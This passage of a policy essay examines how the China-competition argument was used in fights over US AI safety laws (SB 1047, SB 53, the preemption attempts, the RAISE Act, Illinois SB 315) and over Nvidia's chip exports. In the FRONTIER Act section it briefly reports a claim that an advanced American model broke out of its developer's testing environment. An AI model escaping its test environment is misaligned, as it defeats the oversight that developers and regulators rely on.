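Two groups of lobbyists avoided naming China. SIIA and CTA (2024), which represent technology companies, told Newsom that the bill would weaken national security and push users towards "less safe foreign models". This was a better argument than the general warning about falling behind, because the threat of liability could have discouraged American companies from releasing open-weight models. But the United States now trails China in open-weight models even without SB 1047. The other group, a coalition that included NetChoice (2024), cited Europe as a warning that regulation harms a technology industry.

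Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Elon Musk supported it, as did more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, who wrote to Newsom that it was feasible to test powerful models for severe harms. Anthropic had refused to support the original version, but on August 21 it told Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs" (Anthropic, 2024). Amodei often warned about Chinese AI and wanted tighter export controls, but neither of Anthropic's letters on the bill mentioned China.

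### Why Newsom vetoed it

The legislature passed the bill after receiving these warnings about China. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, and in his veto message Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons:

- The bill selected models by their cost and size, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The public could get a "false sense of security".
- It applied strict standards even to basic uses of a large model, without asking whether the model was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data.
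- It was not based on enough evidence about what AI systems can do and how they are developing.

Lofgren and the NetChoice coalition had also complained about weak evidence. But Newsom rejected OpenAI and Lofgren's argument that the subject belonged to the federal government, which was the part of OpenAI's case that relied on China. He wrote that he disagreed with people who thought California had no role in regulating AI's national security risks, and that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress failed to act.

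Newsom worried about innovation and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Some of that worry may have been about foreign competition, but a governor has reason to protect his state's most valuable industry even without foreign rivals.

By the tests set out earlier, there is little evidence that the China argument blocked SB 1047. Governor Newsom, who vetoed the bill, didn't give it as a reason. The August amendments responded mainly to complaints about state powers, criminal penalties and small developers. Ordinary political opposition is also a strong explanation, since many of California's largest technology companies opposed the bill, as did prominent Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi. Brice (2024), in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*, credited the investors with a "winning crusade", but their victory doesn't show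 which of their arguments worked. Still, Newsom may have heard more about China in private, and politicians don't always give all their reasons.

Senator Scott Wiener complained that Governor Newsom's veto message was contradictory because Newsom faulted the bill both for doing too little and for going too far. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener also said he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while there was still time to amend the bill.

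### SB 53, the lighter law that passed

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and other experts to recommend rules for frontier models. Wiener used their work to write SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after rejecting SB 1047. It took effect in January 2026.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | More than 10^26 operations; the main duties apply only if the developer has annual revenue above $500 million |
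| Safety plan | Publish it, follow it and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish it and follow it |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, then 30 percent for later violations | $1 million per violation |

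SB 53 is close to what Anthropic proposed in July 2024, which was that companies write their own safety plans and that the state punish them for lying about those plans. Anthropic had also suggested the 15-day deadline. It had wanted companies with poor plans to share liability for a catastrophe, but SB 53 leaves that out. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, saying the bill relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

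OpenAI was slower to accept the bill. While it was still before the legislature, OpenAI again argued, in its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, that consistent federal rules would preserve America's edge over China. After Newsom signed the law, OpenAI welcomed it as a step towards matching state and federal rules, and Meta called it a positive step. Andreessen Horowitz liked some provisions but still objected to a state regulating how companies develop AI.

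Newsom signed SB 53 eight months after DeepSeek's R1 made Chinese competition a much more prominent issue. If fear of China had been the main reason for his 2024 veto of SB 1047, the new bill should have been harder to sign. The comparison is imperfect because SB 53 required much less than SB 1047.

SB 53 also does little to restrain the race between companies. It allows a company to weaken its safety plan if it publishes and explains the change. Anthropic loosened its own safety policy in February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect. Parts of the industry still wanted Congress or the White House to override such state laws, and they relied much more heavily on the China argument in that campaign.

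## The campaign to stop state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

American politicians made at least six attempts to pause or override state AI laws between May 2025 and September 2026. Five needed approval from Congress, and none of those had become law by early December 2026. The sixth, an executive order, left the state laws in force. Supporters of these attempts cited China throughout. OpenAI had asked the federal government for protection from state laws, but by the spring of 2026 it was supporting one.

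### What the companies asked for

In early 2025 the White House asked for advice on a national AI Action Plan and received more than 8,700 submissions, according to TechTarget. OpenAI (2025) sent one signed by Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs. It warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030 and listed American state laws among China's "strategic advantages". It argued that such laws are "easier to enforce with domestic AI companies than PRC-based companies", so they would slow OpenAI more than DeepSeek.

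The argument is partly right, because a state can't easily fine a Chinese developer that only posts its model's weights online. But it would count equally against a federal law, as would OpenAI's case against SB 1047.

OpenAI proposed a voluntary arrangement rather than a federal law to replace the state ones. Companies would let the government test their models, and in return they would get intelligence about security threats, an easier route to government contracts, and protection from state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI gave SB 1047 as an example of such a rule.

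The submission also counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures, a number that other supporters of preemption repeated. Most state bills never become law, so the number of laws is a better measure of the burden. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reported nearly 100 state AI laws in July 2025 and nearly 1,000 more pending proposals.

Meyer (2025) compared the companies' submissions in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* and showed that the others agreed with OpenAI about China but wanted different things. Google also wanted the federal government to override state laws on frontier models. It would accept federal rules for particular uses of AI, as long as developers were not responsible when customers misused their models. Anthropic asked for tighter limits on chip exports and for strong government testing of models.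 According to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, Meta wanted President Trump to declare by executive order that companies may train on copyrighted data.

The investors at Andreessen Horowitz spoke for startups, which they call "Little Tech". *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025) presented these smaller firms as a source of American strength in AI. OpenAI, Google and Meta asked for policies that would have lowered their legal risks however far behind China was, so the submissions are poor evidence of how much state laws would help China.

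### A ten-year pause, removed by 99 votes to 1

On May 22, 2025, the House of Representatives passed Trump's large tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Ordinary preemption replaces state laws with federal ones, while a moratorium suspends state power without requiring any federal rule (Center for American Progress, 2025). In climate policy, by contrast, the Clean Air Act sets a national minimum that states may exceed. The House text would have suspended state safety rules for frontier models, although Congress had passed none of its own.

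The moratorium was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios also supported it.

*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collected examples of supporters citing China to argue for the moratorium. The leader of a technology trade group called it "important in the race against China". Advertisements said "we can't let China get the upper hand". Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" instead of burdening developers with European-style rules.

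The Senate version tied the pause to $500 million of new broadband funding. Legislators in all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors still opposed it, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, worried about how the pause would affect state laws on children's safety and privacy. She and Cruz agreed to shorten the pause to five years and exempt some of those laws.

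Blackburn abandoned the deal within a day. She told the Senate on July 1, "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," and said that states had passed the protections that Congress had not (IAPP, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*).

The Senate then removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. In remarks reported by PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, Cruz blamed several opponents who he said "hated the moratorium", including China, Newsom and the leader of a teachers' union, but he left out the Republican governors.

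The margin makes the idea look more unpopular than it was. Cruz voted to remove the provision once the compromise had collapsed, and the only senator who voted the other way, Thom Tillis, opposed the whole budget bill. A five-year pause might have survived if Blackburn had kept to the deal. Still, this was a serious defeat for the China argument, because its supporters had the White House, some of the country's richest companies and a majority in both chambers on their side. Many Republicans cared more about the powers of their states and about laws protecting children.

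Supporters repeated the argument after they lost. Daniel Castro, of the Center for Data Innovation, told StateScoop that America had to compete with China's national strategies and should not "shackle its AI companies" with conflicting state rules.

### The White House acts without Congress

The AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, came out later that July. Its main goal was dominance, and it predicted that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". It also promised to cut red tape. NetChoice (2025), the technology trade group that had opposed SB 1047, praised the plan for recognising the danger of 50 different sets of state rules.

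In November, Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", according to the legal group WLF (2026). Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader in the House, wanted to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. He gave up in early December, conceding that the bill wasn't the "best place" for it. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributed both defeats to supporters' attempts to remove state rules without offering a meaningful federal standard.

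On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force could argue that a law unconstitutionally burdened trade between states or conflicted with existing federal law.

A president can't cancel a state law by order. OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote to its submission that preemption would need an act of Congress. JD Supra described the result as "managed conflict", in which states keep their authority and federal agencies dispute how they use it. The threat of a lawsuit may still discourage a state from passing a law, but this is hard to measure because nobody can count the bills that legislators decided not to write.

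### Federal rules in exchange for state ones

In 2026, members of Congress began offering federal safety rules in return for preemption of state AI laws. Three proposals mattered most. The details below come from *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026), *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relied on Reuters reporting.

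| Proposal | Effect on state laws | New federal rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Great American AI Act (House draft, June) | Overrides laws on AI development for three years | A national framework for AI |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill, July) | One national standard for transparency, audits and reports on catastrophic risk | Safety plans, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size |
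| Senate draft (September) | Overrides state AI laws | A duty of care for AI companies, and a government power to block unsafe models |

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led both House proposals. Trahan had already drawn considerable criticism for the three-year preemption, according to ArcaMax. The sponsors spent seven weeks collecting comments on the June draft and then narrowed the preemption, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the revised bill would override state safeguards and give whistleblowers no way to report violations.

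The sponsors also mentioned foreign competition, which had been used in 2025 as a reason to have no rules, but in 2026 they used it to support regulation. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed out that an advanced American model had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. She said innovation and guardrails were "both necessary to stay ahead of our adversaries".

None of the three proposals passed Congress before the November elections. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, reported in mid-September that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus and noted that Trump still opposed regulation. By the end of the month, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections concerned electricity bills, according to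 News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

Democrats won both chambers of Congress and will take control in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the mix of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are possible. A Democratic Congress would probably demand more from companies in exchange for preemption than the moratorium's sponsors did, and Trump could veto any resulting bill.

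### Why OpenAI came to support state laws

In May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, an Illinois bill similar to the laws in California and New York. Lehane, who had signed the complaint about state laws fourteen months earlier, now praised "reverse federalism", in which states lead by passing matching laws. He said in Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* that if enough large states agreed, they would "de facto create a national standard".

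Axios explained that the leading developers could accept such a standard and knew how hard it would be to get one from Congress. The state laws had become more alike, which addressed the complaint about a patchwork, and preemption had failed twice. But a state could still enforce its laws more easily against OpenAI than against DeepSeek. If that had been OpenAI's main worry, it should have opposed SB 315 too. Its support suggests that it objected mostly to conflicting rules and liability, and that it no longer believed, if it ever had, that every state safety law helped China.

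Anthropic and OpenAI remained political rivals despite agreeing on one bill. Axios reported that competing super PACs aligned with the two companies were spending millions of dollars on candidates. These committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate their spending with a candidate. The domestic race had therefore spread from products into politics, where companies could try to choose who would write the rules for all of them. The super PACs' spending doesn't show which argument moved voters or politicians, because a committee can pay for advertisements about jobs, children or anything else that helps its candidate.

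Public opinion gave politicians little reason to favour the companies. In a University of Pennsylvania poll quoted by Axios, only 17 percent of Americans believed AI would have a positive effect on the country over the next decade. People can expect AI to do harm and still want the most powerful models to be American, so this result doesn't show that the public wants strict rules even if they would shrink the US lead.

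### What safety laws cost

The blogger Scott Alexander tried to estimate how much AI safety laws would set America back against China in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He considered the kind of duties in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: the largest companies must publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government about serious dangers.

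His estimate has four steps:

1. Two nonprofits that already run similar tests, METR and Apollo Research, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. A large company might pay $25 million for the same work.
2. Training GPT-6 would probably cost between $25 billion and $75 billion, so the tests would add at most a thousandth.
3. People at AI companies told Alexander that staff time, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests themselves. They suggested about 1 percent of training costs in total.
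4. The next round of demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1 percent.

Alexander estimated that the United States had ten times as much compute as China, which he thought gave it a lead of one to two years. At that ratio, an American company that paid an extra 2 percent could still train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's biggest.

We can convert this into time if we assume that the whole lead comes from compute and that each doubling of compute is worth the same number of months. A cost then uses up a share of the lead equal to the logarithm of the cost increase divided by the logarithm of ten.

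| Increase in training cost | Compute advantage left | Share of the lead lost | Time lost from a lead of 1–2 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 percent | 9.8 times | 1 percent | 3–6 days |
| 10 percent | 9.1 times | 4 percent | 2–4 weeks |
| 100 percent | 5 times | 30 percent | 4–7 months |

Alexander favours safety laws and his inputs are rough, but even if his estimate were five times too low, the loss would still be a matter of weeks.

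The estimate is much weaker for laws that delay releases. The best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind in early December 2026, far less than one to two years. A law that made companies hold each finished model for a month of tests would shorten that lead by a month, or a third, even if the tests cost almost nothing. The total loss would stay at one month, however many models were held, if companies trained their next models during the tests. None of the duties that Alexander lists includes a waiting period, so this is an argument against laws that require one, not against the laws that states have passed.

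Andreessen Horowitz made the best case against leaving AI regulation to the states in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*. The firm argued that even a handful of states with different rules could make it hard to offer one product nationwide. It warned that developers would spend their resources on compliance and that "users will simply get their AI products from other countries", possibly including China. It cited DeepSeek as proof that foreign alternatives already existed.

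The cost of complying with different state laws depends on how they differ. One state might require an incident report within 15 days and another within 72 hours, but a company can satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours. It has a serious problem only if one state requires what another forbids, or if each requires a separate audit under its own rules. The first frontier safety laws have mostly differed in ways that a company can handle by meeting the stricter requirement, which is partly why OpenAI could accept them.

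Testing burdens smaller firms more because its cost doesn't shrink in proportion to a company's size. On Alexander's figures, $25 million of testing is 0.1 percent of a $25 billion training run but 2.5 percent of a $1 billion one. California and New York therefore exempted developers with lower revenue from the main duties in their laws. Laws on the use of AI are more likely to reach small firms. Alexander himself criticised Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in decisions to assess it every year for discrimination, notify the people affected and let them appeal.

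He thought such laws could help China more than safety laws would. China's plan, as he describes it, is to accept slightly weaker models and put them to work faster in factories, robots and weapons. A rule that discourages American hospitals and manufacturers from using AI would slow the United States where China hopes to win. The ten-year moratorium covered both kinds of law, so its supporters could point to the drawbacks of one kind while also removing the other.

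The remaining worry is that rules will grow stricter, which has already happened to some extent. California required companies to publish safety plans in 2025, Illinois added outside audits in 2026, and the September Senate draft would have let the federal government block a model. Alexander had predicted the audits and expected them to be cheap. The cost of a power to block releases would depend on how often and for how long the government used it. Opponents can reasonably cite foreign competition when objecting to that power, but the argument is weak against a requirement to publish safety plans.

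Safety laws could also help the United States in the international race. SB 53 makes large developers describe how they protect unreleased model weights, which may make those weights harder for Chinese spies to steal. Alexander added that a small accident could cause a panic and much harsher rules, so cheap precautions now might prevent expensive ones later. He concluded that it was too early to know whether the laws would help or hurt the American lead overall.

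### Is a short lead worth protecting?

Some American officials believe that even a short lead could be decisive. Vice President JD Vance warned that if the United States paused to work on safety, Americans might "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told the military that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what people want. In May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a more diplomatic reason to stay ahead, saying that China was willing to agree on a safety protocol only because the United States was in the lead.

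Vance was talking about a pause, which no state has passed. His fear could be justified and still have little bearing on an audit law.

The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that the contest is not a race because it has no finish line. They say weapons have always spread to rivals, and that AI spreads faster because developers can copy published research, hire one another's staff and learn from released models. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. The company said little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later.

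They accept that some technological leads last. Western companies have stayed ahead for decades in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, both of which depend on factories and practical know-how. They also accept that an American lead in AI has some value, and want governments to weigh it against safety, as they would with medicines or cars.

Arbel and Tokson's argument depends most on what happens when AI begins to improve itself. If AI speeds up its own development enough, a company three months ahead could finish much further ahead, and months would matter as much as Vance believes. The two expect chips, energy and diminishing returns to slow this process. They add that racing to superintelligence before anybody can control it would be reckless whoever won. Someone who expects rapid self-improvement should therefore worry more about both losing the race and winning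 it carelessly, so this expectation alone doesn't settle whether to regulate.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri accepts that national security matters but argues that removing rules doesn't improve it. He rejects three assumptions he says the case for deregulation requires: that a faster country gains a lasting lead, that regulation slows a country down substantially, and that the extra speed is worth more to its security than the safeguards it gives up.

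Abiri's evidence for the first point is that the gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. That figure comes from Stanford's yearly survey, whose vote-based ratings are a weak guide to performance on hard tasks. On the second point, he overstates his case by crediting environmental rules with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. A review he cites supports the more modest claim that such rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. His third point is the most useful because it adds a risk that Alexander's arithmetic leaves out. A careless American release can give terrorists or hostile states the dangerous abilities that the race was supposed to keep from them.

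Abiri also groups his article with others that dispute the idea of an AI arms race. One is *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had warned with Stephen Cave in 2018 that talk of a race could help start one.

### What New York and Illinois require

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and they can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

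These laws cover every large developer, so no company can get ahead of another by skipping the audit or hiding an accident. That matters most for companies that would otherwise do less than the law requires, and least for Anthropic and OpenAI, which already published safety plans and tested their models.

The laws do much less to slow the domestic race, since each company still decides how quickly to train its models, when to release them and largely what its safety plan contains. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leading company cuts its precautions because a rival is close behind. Publishing those precautions doesn't widen its lead. To prevent the cuts, a law would have to set the level of precautions itself, which these laws mostly don't do.

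Audits could still weaken one cause of the race. OpenAI's safety policy lets it lower its safeguards in response to a rival's weaker ones, which it has to judge from outside. A reliable audit could show that the rival's safeguards were better than they looked, which would remove OpenAI's excuse for lowering its own. It could also confirm that they were weaker, which would give OpenAI firmer grounds for doing so.

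The September Senate draft came closest of the campaign's proposals to limiting the race directly, because it would have let the government block a release and so stop a company from gaining by rushing it. But the draft would also have overridden the state laws, so companies could have faced fewer limits than before if the federal regulator was weak.

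## Nvidia and the sale of AI chips to China

Opponents of state AI laws cited competition with China as a reason not to regulate American companies, but supporters of chip export limits cite it as a reason to restrict Nvidia. Nvidia designs the chips that most AI developers use, and the US government limits which ones the company may sell to China. For years Nvidia argued that these limits help China, while Anthropic argues that loosening them would give away the main American advantage.

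### How the controls work

An American company needs a licence from the Commerce Department to sell China a data-centre chip above a set performance level. The government introduced these controls in October 2022 and later tightened them. To score a chip, officials multiply its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. The main limit is 4,800. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China, scores about 2,400.

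With enough H200s, a Chinese company could train much larger models. At 40 percent of their top speed, which is normal for a large training run, 80,000 H200s would perform about 82 trillion trillion operations in 30 days. By Epoch AI's estimates, that is more than OpenAI used to train GPT-5 and about 20 times what Moonshot used to train Kimi K2 Thinking.

### From the H20 ban to the defence bill

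The Trump administration halted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales.

That December, Trump approved sales of the far more powerful H200. The chips passed through the United States on their way to China so that the U.S. government could collect a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). From January 2026, the Commerce Department decided on each licence application individually. Jeffrey Kessler, the department's head of export controls, pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports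 to China*.

In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). China's government was one obstacle, but it began letting in limited numbers in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The United States had apparently licensed each buyer to receive up to 100,000 chips, but the buyers had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

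Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended in October. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips.

On November 12, Jensen Huang reportedly resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid a scandal over his reported relationship with a Chinese businesswoman whom American authorities reportedly suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, noted that no public finding had shown that Huang broke export laws.

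Within days, the Commerce Department issued a rule against a common way around the controls. Chinese companies had been renting chips in foreign data centres, which was legal because the law covered sales and not remote use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the terms:

- A seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide Chinese companies with computing power above a combined score of 12 million. That is about 760 H200s.
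- Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence.
- Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, with an exception for American companies operating there.

The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), called the rule "long-awaited" but also a sign of the Huang affair's influence. The affair therefore probably affected the rule's timing more than its content.

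On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)).

Congress was preparing to go further. In July, legislators added three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, and Beijing objected (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. The terms below come from Faisal (2026), *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

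| Bill | What it would do |
| --- | --- |
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months; restrict remote access; give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Make exporters track where advanced chips are after they leave the country, or monitor their stock |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, giving allied governments 150 days to match the American rules |

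Congress had not passed the defence bill by the first days of December.

### Would China stay dependent on Nvidia?

Huang said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". His argument is partly about software. Most developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and switching to another company's chips means rewriting and retesting a lot of code. If Chinese developers keep buying from Nvidia, they keep building on American technology. If they can't buy from Nvidia, they have to buy from Huawei, which then gains the revenue and experience to improve its chips and perhaps sell them abroad.

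This argument is plausible. Analysts quoted in Ng's *Would Jensen Huang's fall dent China's AI ambitions?* (2026) agreed that tighter controls could speed up Chinese chipmaking even as they hurt Chinese AI companies in the short term. But China was trying to replace foreign chips long before the 2022 controls. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) notes that China launched its Made in China 2025 programme and a large state investment fund for chips years earlier. It also cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, which projects that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

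Huawei's problem is mostly supply, because China can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines and struggles to make enough high-speed memory. A ban on Nvidia's chips increases demand for Huawei's, but Huawei can't meet that demand without better equipment. Nvidia's argument is therefore stronger against controls on chips alone than against the defence bill's controls, which would cover the machines too.

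China's reluctance to buy H200s weakens Nvidia's case further. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather create demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. A government with that aim won't let its companies become dependent on Nvidia just because Nvidia is willing to sell. China's reluctance also makes the sales less dangerous, since it refused most of the H200s it could have had.

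The disagreement is partly about timing. Export controls could slow Chinese models over the next two years and strengthen Chinese chipmakers over the next ten. Anthropic expects AI that can transform the economy by 2028, so it cares most about the next two years. Someone who expects the competition to last for decades has more reason to worry about losing the Chinese market permanently.

### What Chinese developers say they lack

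Anthropic considers compute the most important American advantage and hopes that tighter controls and a crackdown on distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It cites a study's estimate that, with stronger restrictions, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

Chinese developers mostly agree with Anthropic about the value of chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money. Anthropic quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge" and doubted that imports would slow China's efforts to make its own. These executives want more chips and may exaggerate the shortage. But they also have reasons to play it down, because admitting a weakness is awkward for a company that needs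 investors and the Chinese government maintains that the controls are futile.

Chinese companies have also obtained many chips that the controls should have kept from them:

- American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. That is about as much as Nvidia sold there under licence in its best recent quarter.
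- The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia, according to Anthropic.
- Reuters found more than $3 billion of Chinese projects designed around restricted Nvidia chips, after reading over 150 contracts, plans and other documents. The sum includes buildings, power systems and purchases that may never happen.

Huang said in 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero. The research firm IDC estimated that Nvidia still supplied 34 percent of the AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Kessler said in mid-July that hardly any H200s had arrived, so H200 licences can't explain much of that share. Reuters cautioned that Huang's and IDC's figures measure different things and don't show how restricted chips reached their users.

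Technopolis News states that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. If so, the export controls failed to keep the best chips from Chinese developers. They could still have limited how many chips each developer had and raised the price, which would fit Chinese developers' complaints about scarcity.

### Who applies the China argument consistently?

Anyone who opposes safety laws because they would shrink the American lead should worry much more about chip sales. Scott Alexander estimates that safety laws would shrink a lead based on having ten times China's compute by about 1 percent. If chip sales increased China's compute by a quarter, the American compute advantage would fall from ten times to eight, which by the same formula would shrink the lead by about 10 percent.

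| | Limits on AI developers | Chip sales to China | Interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | Huang warned that state rules would help China | Supported sales until late 2026 | Sells chips to developers everywhere |
| Trump administration | Cited China against rules | Blocked, allowed and then restricted them | Collected a share of the sales |
| Microsoft | Wanted the moratorium on state laws | Supported limits in 2025 | Develops AI and buys chips |
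| OpenAI | Cited China against state laws, then supported one | Supported controls, with doubts | Develops AI and buys chips |
| Anthropic | Supports safety laws | Opposes sales | Develops AI and buys chips |

Huang used the China argument against state rules in November 2025. He told the Financial Times that China would win the AI race and complained that American states could produce 50 different sets of regulations. He was also trying to sell China better chips. The two positions are consistent only if winning means that the world runs on American chips. If it means having the best models, the sales would help the nearest foreign competitor.

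Nvidia has more money at stake in China than its direct sales there. The $2.4 billion was only 2 percent of the $115.8 billion in revenue that Nvidia reported for that quarter. But the investment bank Jefferies estimated that the new rule on remote access could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion next year, because many of its customers in other countries serve Chinese companies. Kress replied that demand from other buyers would make up for the loss. Losing China costs Nvidia little as long as it can sell every chip it makes, but would cost it more in a slump.

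The administration has the same difficulty as Huang. In May 2026, Trump postponed his order on a voluntary review of frontier models, partly because he didn't want to endanger the lead over China, while his government was licensing H200 sales there. Officials believed that controlled sales could preserve American leadership, according to dig.watch's *AI race shows diverging paths for China and the US*, and the H200 is a generation old. That may justify the sales, but it doesn't explain why a voluntary review would threaten the lead more than the sale of tens of thousands of chips.

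Microsoft's positions are consistent, but neither went against its interests. In 2025 it supported the Gain AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers, including Microsoft, before selling to China. OpenAI also applied the argument to both subjects. In the submission where it complained about state laws, it also supported keeping advanced chips from China, although Sam Altman said in August 2025 that he doubted export controls would work.

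Anthropic cites competition with China as a reason to restrict chip sales, but not as a reason to avoid safety laws. It connects these positions by arguing that a close race would make companies rush and governments reluctant to regulate, so a longer American lead would make safety rules easier to adopt. The position also suits Anthropic's business. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that the company competes with Chinese open models (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Fewer chips for Chinese developers would mean weaker competitors, and perhaps more chips for Anthropic.

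Nvidia has changed sides on chip export controls. It lobbied successfully, with White House support, to keep the Gain AI Act out of the 2025 defence bill. In September 2026 it was again asking the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). At a Senate hearing on December 3, Senator Jim Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting his bill and was "now" in favour of it. That week Nvidia also announced that many of its foreign customers would have to use software that can track its chips.

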